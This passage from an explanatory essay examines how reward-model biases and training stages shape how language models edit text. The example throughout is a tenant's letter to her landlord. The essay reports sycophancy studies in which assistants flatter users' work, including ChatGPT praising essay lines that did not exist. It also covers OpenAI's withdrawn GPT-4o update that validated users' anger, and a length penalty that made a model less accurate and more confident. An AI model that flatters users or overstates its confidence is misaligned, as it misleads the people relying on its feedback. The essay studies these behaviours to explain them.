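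Zhou and colleagues' version of this training looks more successful, but the retrained model probably learned to treat some of the added features as signs of a bad answer. For a reward model built on Llama 3.1, the rate of switching to the worse answer fell from 31.2% to 9.3%. However, the retrained model picked the better answer in 83.7% of the altered pairs and only 77.2% of the originals, and a model that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. Penalizing the features helps in this test because the worse answer has the feature for seven of the nine biases that apply to reward models. Outside the test, it could lead the model to reject good answers that are long or well formatted.

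Correcting scores after training can run into the same trouble. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried a method that estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts it. One reward model's accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style. On pairs where the better answer did, it fell from 88% to 60%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%. (An early benchmark, AlpacaEval, applied a similar idea to rankings in 2024, with a win rate adjusted for length.)

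More selective corrections work better. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it. This reduced the length bias with little loss of accuracy, and the same method worked for hedging. It failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

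Liu and colleagues' method chooses which features to correct for each new set of answers. It raised the reward models' average agreement with voters on their 1,000 difficult pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%, whereas retraining on counterexamples reached only 37.0%. They also trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, using one of the reward models. The chat model's average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the corrected one. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the shorter answers slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29.

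## Does "better" also mean more agreeable and more confident?

Suppose Ana adds a line to her request: "I wrote this myself and I'm quite pleased with it." Her message to Mr Doyle hasn't changed, so an assistant that judged only the text would give the same advice. But language models often give warmer feedback on work that the user says they like. This is a form of sycophancy, and models used to judge answers also tend to favour it when they compare them.

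Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked for comments on maths solutions, arguments and poems, first without giving any opinion, then with a line saying that the user liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the added line made the comments more positive. The assistants were more positive about texts the user claimed to like or to have written, and more negative about texts the user claimed to dislike.

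The claims of authorship were false, since models had generated the arguments and poems, and the maths solutions came from a public dataset. Still, most people would soften their comments if they knew the author was listening, which we usually consider tactful. We can't tell from the test whether an assistant raised its opinion of a poem or only phrased the same opinion more kindly.

Other measures of sycophancy have the same problem. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite people's comments on personal disputes to engage more warmly with the person asking, without changing conclusions such as that the person was in the wrong. The rewrites scored as substantially more sycophantic than the originals.

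### Are current models still like this?

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes a similar feedback test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The model's average score for positive feedback was 49%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered this to 25% or 35%, depending on their wording. Removing selected parts of the network, a method the researchers had developed against other kinds of sycophancy, left it at 50%. The percentages appear to come from only 22 arguments and 28 poems, so they are rough. A lower score means the feedback was less positive, not necessarily fairer.

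For newer models, the evidence comes mostly from other tasks. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models praise a user's answer more than it deserves. On moral questions, GPT-5.4 did so in 54% of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 68%. Claude's rate was only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. Most of the praise was for the answer rather than for the user's intelligence or effort. A letter to a landlord has no single correct version, so feedback on it is probably more like feedback on the moral questions than on the chemistry questions.

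Agreement also depends on how users express their opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on yes-or-no questions about everyday choices between two reasonable options, such as what to name a cat. When the user had already settled on a name, agreement was an average of 24 points higher than for a neutral question, with increases in all but one model. But many newer models agreed less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points. If the same holds for drafts, which Parikh didn't test, Ana would get a more critical answer to "This is good, right?" than to "I'm happy with this."

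Applying such results to drafts is risky, though. Syco-bench, an online benchmark, has four tests of sycophancy, including one for whether a model favours an idea more when it is the user's own. Models' scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a model that shows little sycophancy of one kind may still show another kind.

Sycophancy seems to be widespread across different companies' models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 102 models' replies to users who were leaning towards one of two options. Every model, on average, gave more considerations for the user's preferred option than against it. Later releases showed no trend towards more sycophancy.

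### Does agreeable feedback lead to worse writing?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested feedback on e-mails much like Ana's. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version without these instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

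In the writing study, 198 people each wrote two e-mails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one asking a property manager to deal with noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got feedback at least twice from one version of the model, and then revised the e-mail themselves. The model had instructions not to rewrite it for them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded every draft from 0 to 5 on a scale taken from an English exam, without being told which version had given the feedback.

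The quality of the final e-mails didn't differ significantly between the four versions. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference, and the exam rubric didn't measure whether a property manager would act on the e-mail. Still, there was no sign that sycophantic feedback seriously harmed the writing.

Naveed and Fain also report that users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Users rated the two sycophantic versions no better than the uninstructed one, perhaps because GPT-5.4-mini is already agreeable enough by default. On one benchmark, the uninstructed model agreed with users' stated views in 72% of cases.

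### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

If users like agreeable answers, training on their choices can make a model more agreeable. Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer such answers, using 15,000 pairs of answers from preference data published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was still modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

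OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal.

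Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and launched it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Editing has the same problem, because Ana might give a flattering edit a thumbs-up tonight, before she knows whether it got the boiler fixed.

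### Praising a draft while changing its argument

In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini turned a student's wariness of self-driving cars into support for developing them, and people who relied heavily on a model submitted more neutral essays. These results are compatible with sycophancy, even though we might expect an agreeable assistant to leave a writer's argument alone. A person who asks for an improvement is asking for changes, so a model can comply by changing a lot.

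Whether an assistant praises a draft is therefore separate from whether it preserves what the draft says. An assistant could tell Ana that her message is clear and considerate, then replace "nobody did" with "I understand that Tuesday's visit may have been delayed". It could also criticize her message harshly and correct only the commas.

Praise doesn't even show that the model has read the text. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT about her essays. ChatGPT called her writing "clear" and "intimate", and praised lines that did not appear in the essay.

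Sharma and colleagues varied who had supposedly written a text but asked only for comments, while Abdulhai and colleagues asked for revisions but didn't vary how the user claimed to feel about the draft. An experiment that varied these claims and asked for revisions could show whether "I wrote this" makes a model preserve more of the argument or only makes it add a compliment.

### Do edits make a text sound more certain?

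The change from "nobody did" to "may have been delayed" also makes Ana sound less sure. Hedging marks a claim as uncertain or limited, with words such as "may" or "in most cases". Boosters, such as "must" or "undoubtedly", make a claim sound more certain. Both affect a text's expressed confidence, which is how certain it sounds, whether or not it is right.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, counted hedges and boosters in 106 essays by Chinese university students, before and after four models had polished them. These are the averages per 1,000 words:

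| Version | Hedges | Boosters | "We", "you", "our" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 8.0 | 9.3 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6.5 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

All four models cut boosters, but only Gemini and Qwen clearly cut hedges. Gemini removed about half of each. DeepSeek's small increase in hedges could be chance, since the counts varied a lot between essays. These figures don't show a general move towards certainty. The large and consistent change was a drop in words that address or include the reader.

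Some individual claims did become stronger. One student was "for" students taking part-time jobs to cover their expenses, which Qwen changed to "I strongly advocate". Another wrote that smoking in restaurants harms everyone and added, "I think it is an irresponsible behavior". GPT-4o rewrote this to call secondhand smoke "universally acknowledged as a severe health hazard". Deleting "I think" turns an opinion into a statement of fact, and a short list of hedges and boosters can miss such changes.

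Liu and Zhu chose these examples to illustrate their argument, and not all of them are convincing. They say that changing "I feel it is not advisable" to "I do not generally advise" hardens the student's position, but "generally" is itself a hedge.

*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians editing AI-drafted medical notes added 10,381 hedges and removed 6,990 in the passages they reworded. About 84% of these passages had no hedging before or after the edit. Among the rest, 4,803 had hedging only after the edit and 3,135 had it only before. Perhaps the drafts made some findings sound too definite, although clinicians may also hedge to protect themselves.

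We don't know whether a plain "make this better" usually adds hedges or removes them, because there is little direct evidence. Liu and Zhu's prompt asked for the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse", a fairly specific register, and the clinicians were correcting records rather than polishing prose. The essays suggest that the effect depends on the model.

### Do readers reward certainty?

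Hedging can lower an answer's rating even when the hedge is accurate. Fein and colleagues found that reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that opened with a hedge, and arena voters dislike tentative answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other studies with similar findings. In one, by Leng and colleagues, reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence. Others found that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

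In an experiment also covered by that review, Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors when the text sounded assertive. So a rater can approve of an assertive wrong answer without knowingly choosing style over truth. Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness when people compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably.

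Model judges also penalize hedging in longer texts. *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote 504 scientific papers in a confident and a cautious style and had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing the added boosters (words that express certainty) made a significant difference only to Claude, which preferred the version that kept them.

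Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered the scores too. If the reviewers simply rewarded confidence, those scores should have risen. The researchers inserted the words with dictionaries and simple rules, so some of the edited sentences may have been clumsy or contradictory, as in "this clearly may suggest". Clumsy edits could also explain part of the penalty for added hedges.

### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

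Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when developers try to correct one of these preferences. They trained a small chat model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using a newer Skywork reward model that they kept fixed. For each request, the chat model wrote four answers, which the reward model scored. To discourage long answers, the researchers subtracted a penalty from each score:

training score = reward model's score − *λ* × (tokens / 100)

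With *λ* = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points and a 150-token answer loses 12. The longer answer therefore ends up with the higher score only if its reward model score before the penalty is more than 4 points higher.

The team trained the model with *λ* set to 0, 4 and 8. They ran each setting four times from different random starting points, for 600 steps per run. After training, they measured the length of its answers to ordinary requests and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They also asked it 1,000 trivia questions without answer options and had it state how likely each of its answers was to be right. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the trivia answers.

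| Measure | Before training | No penalty | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But with the stronger penalty, the model got far fewer trivia questions right, while its stated confidence rose slightly. That confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with it.

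The runs without a penalty are the most important control. They used the same reward model and training, yet accuracy and confidence hardly changed, so the damage came from the penalty. Multiple-choice scores stayed steady, which suggests that the model hadn't become less capable overall. Lamparth and colleagues also checked for sycophancy by challenging the model's answers. It abandoned 58% of its correct answers when trained without a penalty, 65% with the weaker penalty and 60% with the stronger one, which isn't a significant change. The rate was already 65% before training, so it may have had little room to rise.

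"Overconfident" accurately describes the result, but the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. With the weaker penalty, the changes were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training requests, and larger models might behave differently. A stated probability also differs from assertive wording, and none of the tasks involved editing text. The study shows that a length penalty can have this side effect, but not how often it does.

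### Why fixing one preference can strengthen another

Hedges make an answer longer, so a reward for length can offset a penalty for hedging. Suppose a reward model compares two answers about Ana's boiler. One states that the landlord has 14 days to repair it. The other adds that this depends on the contract and the season. The reward model gives the second answer 1 extra point for its length and takes off 0.8 for sounding unsure, so the hedged answer wins by 0.2. If a developer removes the reward for length, the hedged answer loses by 0.8, even though the penalty for hedging hasn't changed.

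Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. In their simplest case, the features of answers follow bell curves and the reward model adds up one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and quality. Removing the reward for length then has these effects on the trained model's answers, in standard deviations:

change in confidence = −*r*₁ / *β*

change in quality = −*r*₂ / *β*

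Here *r*₁ is the correlation between length and confidence, and *r*₂ between length and quality, in the answers the model wrote before this training. *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If longer answers tend to be less confident (*r*₁ = −0.4) and slightly better (*r*₂ = 0.2), and *β* is 2, then confidence rises by 0.2 and quality falls by 0.1.

In this simple case, answers become more confident because shorter answers contain fewer hedges, regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty redirected training towards confidence because reward models score confident answers higher, but they didn't test whether those scores played a part. In their experiment, the penalty may simply have removed hedges and useful content along with the padding.

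The side effect may also differ between models. When Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar length penalty on three other models, the remaining problem was excessive refusals. A length penalty might also favour agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. However, the training experiment found no clear sign that the penalty increased agreement.

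Developers can easily miss such side effects because they often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these tests can give identical results whether the correction works, strengthens another bias or lowers quality. The outcome also depends on the chat model that developers then train. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none reported enough to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together in the answers that the chat model writes after training. Each change in OpenAI's GPT-4o update had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI had no such check for sycophancy when it released the update.

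## Why do models from different companies edit in the same direction?

When van Nuenen had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google improve personal stories, all three moved all 13 features in the same direction, even though the companies train their models separately.

Models from different companies may edit in the same direction partly because editing tends to make writing more formal. The professional proofreaders in Sung and colleagues' study also made student essays more formal, and a story with run-on sentences and "gonna" in it has more room to become formal than to become casual. But GPT-4o made the same essays much more formal than the proofreaders did. That difference could come from pretraining text, instruction tuning, preference data, or training material that the companies have in common.

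### Polished prose in the pretraining data

Pretraining text includes a lot of published prose that editors have corrected, and pretraining teaches a model to favour wording that is common in similar texts. If this is the main cause, rewrites should be more predictable than the originals. Base models, which have had pretraining but none of the later stages, should also write in the polished style.

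The first prediction broadly holds. Van Nuenen used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, to measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Rewrites by all three models were less surprising than the originals. However, the drop was largest for GPT-5.4 (Cohen's *d* of 1.18), which edited the stories least, and smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.19), which edited them most. If a tendency towards predictable wording drove the edits, we would expect the opposite order. Correcting spelling and punctuation also makes a text more predictable, and that may account for much of the drop.

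The second prediction mostly fails. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They counted 66 features of grammar and vocabulary. The base versions of Llama 3 used these features at rates close to the human rates. The instruction-tuned versions wrote in a denser style with more nouns, and so did GPT-4o, which has no public base version. GPT-4o used nouns made from verbs and adjectives, such as "consumption", 2.1 times as often as people did, and it used the word "tapestry" in 23% of its texts.

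*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarizes a similar comparison in English and Czech, in which base models also generally matched human style better than tuned models did.

So pretraining alone doesn't produce the polished style, at least in new text, but it could still determine what a model does when asked to improve a text. A base model may associate "improved" with "formal" even though it continues a casual text casually. Asking a base model to edit is a poor test of this, because base models don't follow instructions reliably. *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gave rewriting requests to the base version of Google's PaLM 2. On average, the model made more word-level changes than there were words in the original, and it often lost or invented content.

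### What rewriting datasets count as a good edit

The shared direction may also come from the examples of rewriting used in instruction tuning. The leading companies don't publish theirs, but several research projects have described their own.

Shu and colleagues at Google took many of their examples from Wikipedia's revision history. Encyclopedia articles have few contractions and hardly any first-person writing, so training on them exposes a model to little casual prose. The team discarded formatting changes and pairs of versions that differed very little. For other texts, a model wrote the instructions. For example, it labelled one paragraph about workplace software "A boring sales pitch" and wrote the instruction "make it more engaging".

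The team also wrote an automatic rule for scoring rewrites, which gave zero to any that changed too little. Very small edits, they explain, risk "diminishing the perceived effectiveness of the system". If Ana wanted two commas fixed, the ideal edit would fail this rule. (The rule's printed threshold requires more word changes than the original has words. The human rewrites in the team's own benchmark averaged 0.71 changes per word, so the threshold may be a misprint.)

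Other datasets define improvement by tone. *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (2023) gives guidelines for five kinds of edit: formalize, shorten, elaborate, paraphrase and proofread. Formalizing a text means using formal vocabulary, impersonal expression and standard grammar, which is close to what van Nuenen's models did without being asked. None of the five edits makes a text more casual. *Pay Attention to Your Tone* (2022) introduced a dataset of rewrites that people and GPT-3.5 wrote together, in which the more polite sentence counts as the better one.

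We would expect a model trained on such examples to make large edits towards impersonal, formal prose, whether the request says "improve" or only "rewrite", and van Nuenen found such edits with both requests. But most of these examples come with an instruction that names the goal, and a model can learn to formalize a letter on request without learning to formalize every letter. A training set with many requests for formality and few for casualness might still make the model more formal by default. The examples also come from small research projects from 2022 and 2023, and no evidence shows that GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini learned from them.

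### Where in training does the variety disappear?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), is preference training without a reward model.

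| Version of Olmo 3 | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but with different data. Think lost most of its diversity in the first stage, where it was trained to imitate the reasoning of two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost more at the preference stage. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's training started from the model produced by Think's first stage, but it suggests that the data matters at least as much as the method. "Instruction tuning" or "preference training" in general is therefore too simple an explanation.

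In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested another open family, Tulu 3, on poems. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

On story prompts, the final version of Olmo's Think model used far more varied wording than the base model, but its stories were much more alike in meaning. Similarly, Van Nuenen's rewrites had a richer vocabulary than the originals but were more like one another than the originals were. But the Olmo experiments measure how much a model's answers to one prompt vary, and a model could give 16 nearly identical answers in casual English. They show that later training narrows the range of answers, but they don't explain why it would narrow towards formal prose.

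### Do raters like the words that models overuse?

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to trace particular words to human feedback. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts from medical papers published in 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the tuned one, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned version had been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so this comparison can't show which caused the increases.

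Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the rating process. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, then paired versions of about equal length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, they recruited 400 people from Africa (90%) and Southeast Asia (10%). After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of these were for the version with more of the overused words.

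This evidence is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it reports significance by comparing 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%, an even split. The published figures imply a 95% interval from about 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%.

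The word "nuanced" is also a problem for the theory. It had the largest increase, yet when it appeared in the version with more of the overused words, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Perhaps they had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing, as many people have with "delve".

A very slight preference could still matter, because training draws on many thousands of comparisons and can amplify it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) offers a similar explanation for another habit, the emphatic self-correction ("It isn't a job, it's a calling"). It attributes the habit to marketing copy in the pretraining data and, above all, to human feedback. It describes this explanation as an inference, because it compared human text only with text from tuned models.

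### A preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues propose a more general cause. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may favour typical text whatever its wording.

To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. They measured how typical each answer was by its probability under a base model. When one answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54–62% of pairs.

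Human taste doesn't explain all of this, because GPT-4 made the choices in one of the four datasets. The HelpSteer analysis also did not control for length. Words tend to be easier to predict later in a text, so part of the effect may be the familiar preference for longer answers.

The formal argument starts by splitting an answer's score into two parts:

score = quality + *α* × log(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, and *α* is how strongly raters reward typical text. Training raises the score but applies a penalty, with strength *β*, for moving away from the base model. In the ideal solution, the trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

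*p*^(1 + *α*/*β*) × e^(quality/*β*)

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. That leaves *p* raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from the less likely answers to the more likely ones.

Suppose a base model would write the formal version of Ana's message 50% of the time, the warm one 30% and the firm one 20%, and that all three are equally good. If *α* is twice *β*, the power is 3. The cubes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by 0.16 shows that, after training, the model writes the formal version 78% of the time, the warm one 17% and the firm one 5%, although no rater thought the formal version was better.

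This argument also suggests how pretraining and preference data could work together. If different companies' base models learned from similar text, they would tend to assign the highest probability to the same version of a passage. Raters with an ordinary preference for familiar writing would then push all the models towards that version.

It is less clear whether the push is strong enough. Zhang and colleagues estimate *α* at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, but they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent *α* is only about 0.006. The power would then be about 1.1, a mild effect, with *β* at 0.05, and about 1.6 with *β* at 0.01. Companies don't publish the values of *β* they use.

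*Sample What You Say* (2026) also lists a rival explanation called sharpening, in which training makes already likely answers more likely, even if raters don't prefer typical text.

### Do the known reward biases predict the edits?

If biased rewards shape editing, a model's edits should follow the biases that researchers have measured. Several of them don't.

Huber and Niklaus found that models shortened long essays, which a pure length bias would not predict. In essays on self-driving cars, Llama 3.1 merged sentences 5.5 to 7.8 times per essay on average and added a new sentence less than once in every two essays. The models also made all the groups of English texts in that study slightly more negative on average, although Arena voters' preference for cheerful answers might lead us to expect the opposite. And jargon barely affected the scores given by the reward models that Bharadwaj and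 colleagues tested, which does little to explain why models' edits use longer words.

These failures count against the idea that a model applies the same biases to every task, but they don't rule out preference training as a cause. Researchers measured the biases on answers to questions, and raters may want more detail in an answer about boiler law but a more concise version of their own essay. A reward model scores each response together with the request, so it could have learned both preferences.

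### Do the companies share training material?

Models could also make similar edits because they learned from the same sources, or from each other. For example, according to Karouzos and colleagues, the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, includes text from QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and three GPT models, along with preference pairs that a GPT model judged.

In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained Phi Silica, a small Microsoft model, on 93,000 rewrites of slide text by OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which also graded the results. Phi Silica became better at preserving meaning, but its novelty score fell from 3.59 to 2.92 out of 5, slightly below GPT-5-Chat's 3.13. The researchers attribute the fall to successful imitation of GPT-5-Chat's conservative style. Microsoft's model picked up the editing default of OpenAI's model because Microsoft chose it as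 the standard.

Model-written text can also enter during pretraining. *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation* (2025) describes using one model to polish documents before another is trained on them, so the edited prose in pretraining data may have been edited by a model.

No comparable public record exists for GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini. The companies may hire raters from the same labour pool, but they don't say who their raters are, so this part of the explanation is almost impossible to test from outside.

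Models from different companies are fairly easy to tell apart, which we would not expect if shared material were the main reason they edit in the same direction. Reinhart and colleagues trained a program to identify which of six models, or a person, had written a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and its errors were mostly between larger and smaller versions of the same model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) mapped reviews by six newer models, including GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2, and each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. Shared material could still explain the common direction, since two models can both be more formal than people and differ in other ways.

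Evidence is mixed on whether model-written text in pretraining makes models worse at imitating human styles. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, imitated them very well, and suggests this is partly because it was the last model tested that had not learned from other models' output. But the base version of Llama 3.1, which is newer, did best overall, so some exposure to such text apparently does little harm.

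### An experiment that could separate the causes

Most of this evidence concerns new text rather than edits, and van Nuenen acknowledges that a study of finished models can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages. To show that preference data causes the editing habits, researchers would have to change the data and measure rewriting, which few have done. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data but measured only the reward models' choices. Lamparth and colleagues changed the reward with their length penalty but tested answers to questions, not edits.

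Shu and colleagues came closer by training one rewriting model with a general reward model and another with a reward model that had also learned from their automatic scoring rule. The rewriting model made 0.25 changes per word of the original before reinforcement learning, 0.27 after training with the general reward model, and 0.29 with the scoring rule added. The rule penalized small edits, but adding it made edits only slightly larger, if at all. It also penalized changes of meaning, which would have discouraged larger edits. The requests also said what kind of rewrite to make.

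Olmo 3 would be a good starting point for a proper test. Researchers could take the instruction-tuned version, before any preference training, and train three copies on the same pairs of answers. The first copy would get the original choices. The second would get choices adjusted so that the more formal answer wins only half the time. The third would get randomly picked winners, which would show what the training does by itself. Each version would need several runs, since results can vary a lot between runs.

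Every copy would then receive the same human texts with the request "Make this better". Some of the texts should already be formal, because a model that pulls everything towards a common style would make those less formal, while a model that always adds formality would make them more formal. The researchers would measure contractions, pronouns, word length and total length, and have people check whether each edited text still made the same claims.

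If the preference data causes the formal edits, the first copy should edit more formally than the other two. If all three edit as formally as the version they started from, the tendency predates preference training. The next step would be to repeat the experiment one stage earlier, replacing model-written rewrites in the instruction data with light corrections by human editors.

Giving the same texts to the existing Olmo versions would take much less compute, since it requires no training. It would show at which stage the formal edits appear, but not which part of the data causes them. Neither test would show where the edits come from in GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini, because only the companies have the earlier versions of those models.

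## What happens when the request is repeated?

Suppose Ana isn't satisfied with the model's version of her message, so she pastes it back in and types "make this better" again. In each round, the model applies its default criteria to text already shaped by them, so a tendency too small to notice in one rewrite could become obvious after five. Repetition can also show whether a model keeps pushing a text in one direction or stops once the text reaches a particular style.

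For example, suppose the first rewrite takes Ana's message from 50 words to 70. The model may add about 20 words whenever anyone asks for an improvement. Alternatively, it may move each message halfway towards a typical length of 90 words. After one round, the two look the same:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 words each time | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 150 |
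| Moves halfway to 90 words | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 89 |

Small differences between models can also grow. When Laban and colleagues gave models exact editing instructions, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% for preserving the content after two edits. After 20 edits, GPT 5 scored 48% and Kimi 64%.

### Does the text stop changing?

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. Each request contained only the paper's title and the latest version of its abstract. The researchers measured each edit as the smallest number of character changes needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

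At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, the first edit changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth only 0.03%. Every abstract reached a point where GPT-5.5 returned it unchanged, after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts did so, after an average of 4.7 rounds. The average size of the edits at that setting closely followed the curve

size of edit ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923*t*) + 0.007

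where *t* is 0 for the first edit, 1 for the second and so on. This gives edits of about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the first four rounds. They level off at 0.7%, because the model keeps adjusting punctuation, hyphens and the odd phrase.

These abstracts moved towards a stopping point, but the prompt included criteria such as clarity and conciseness, and an instruction to leave any already optimal sentence unchanged. GPT-5.5 may have stopped partly because it was following that instruction. A bare "make this better" has no such instruction and suggests that the user still wants changes. On Hacker News, a programmer posting as f311a (2025) complained that models asked to improve well-written code rarely call it good enough, and that 50–60% of their general improvements are useless.

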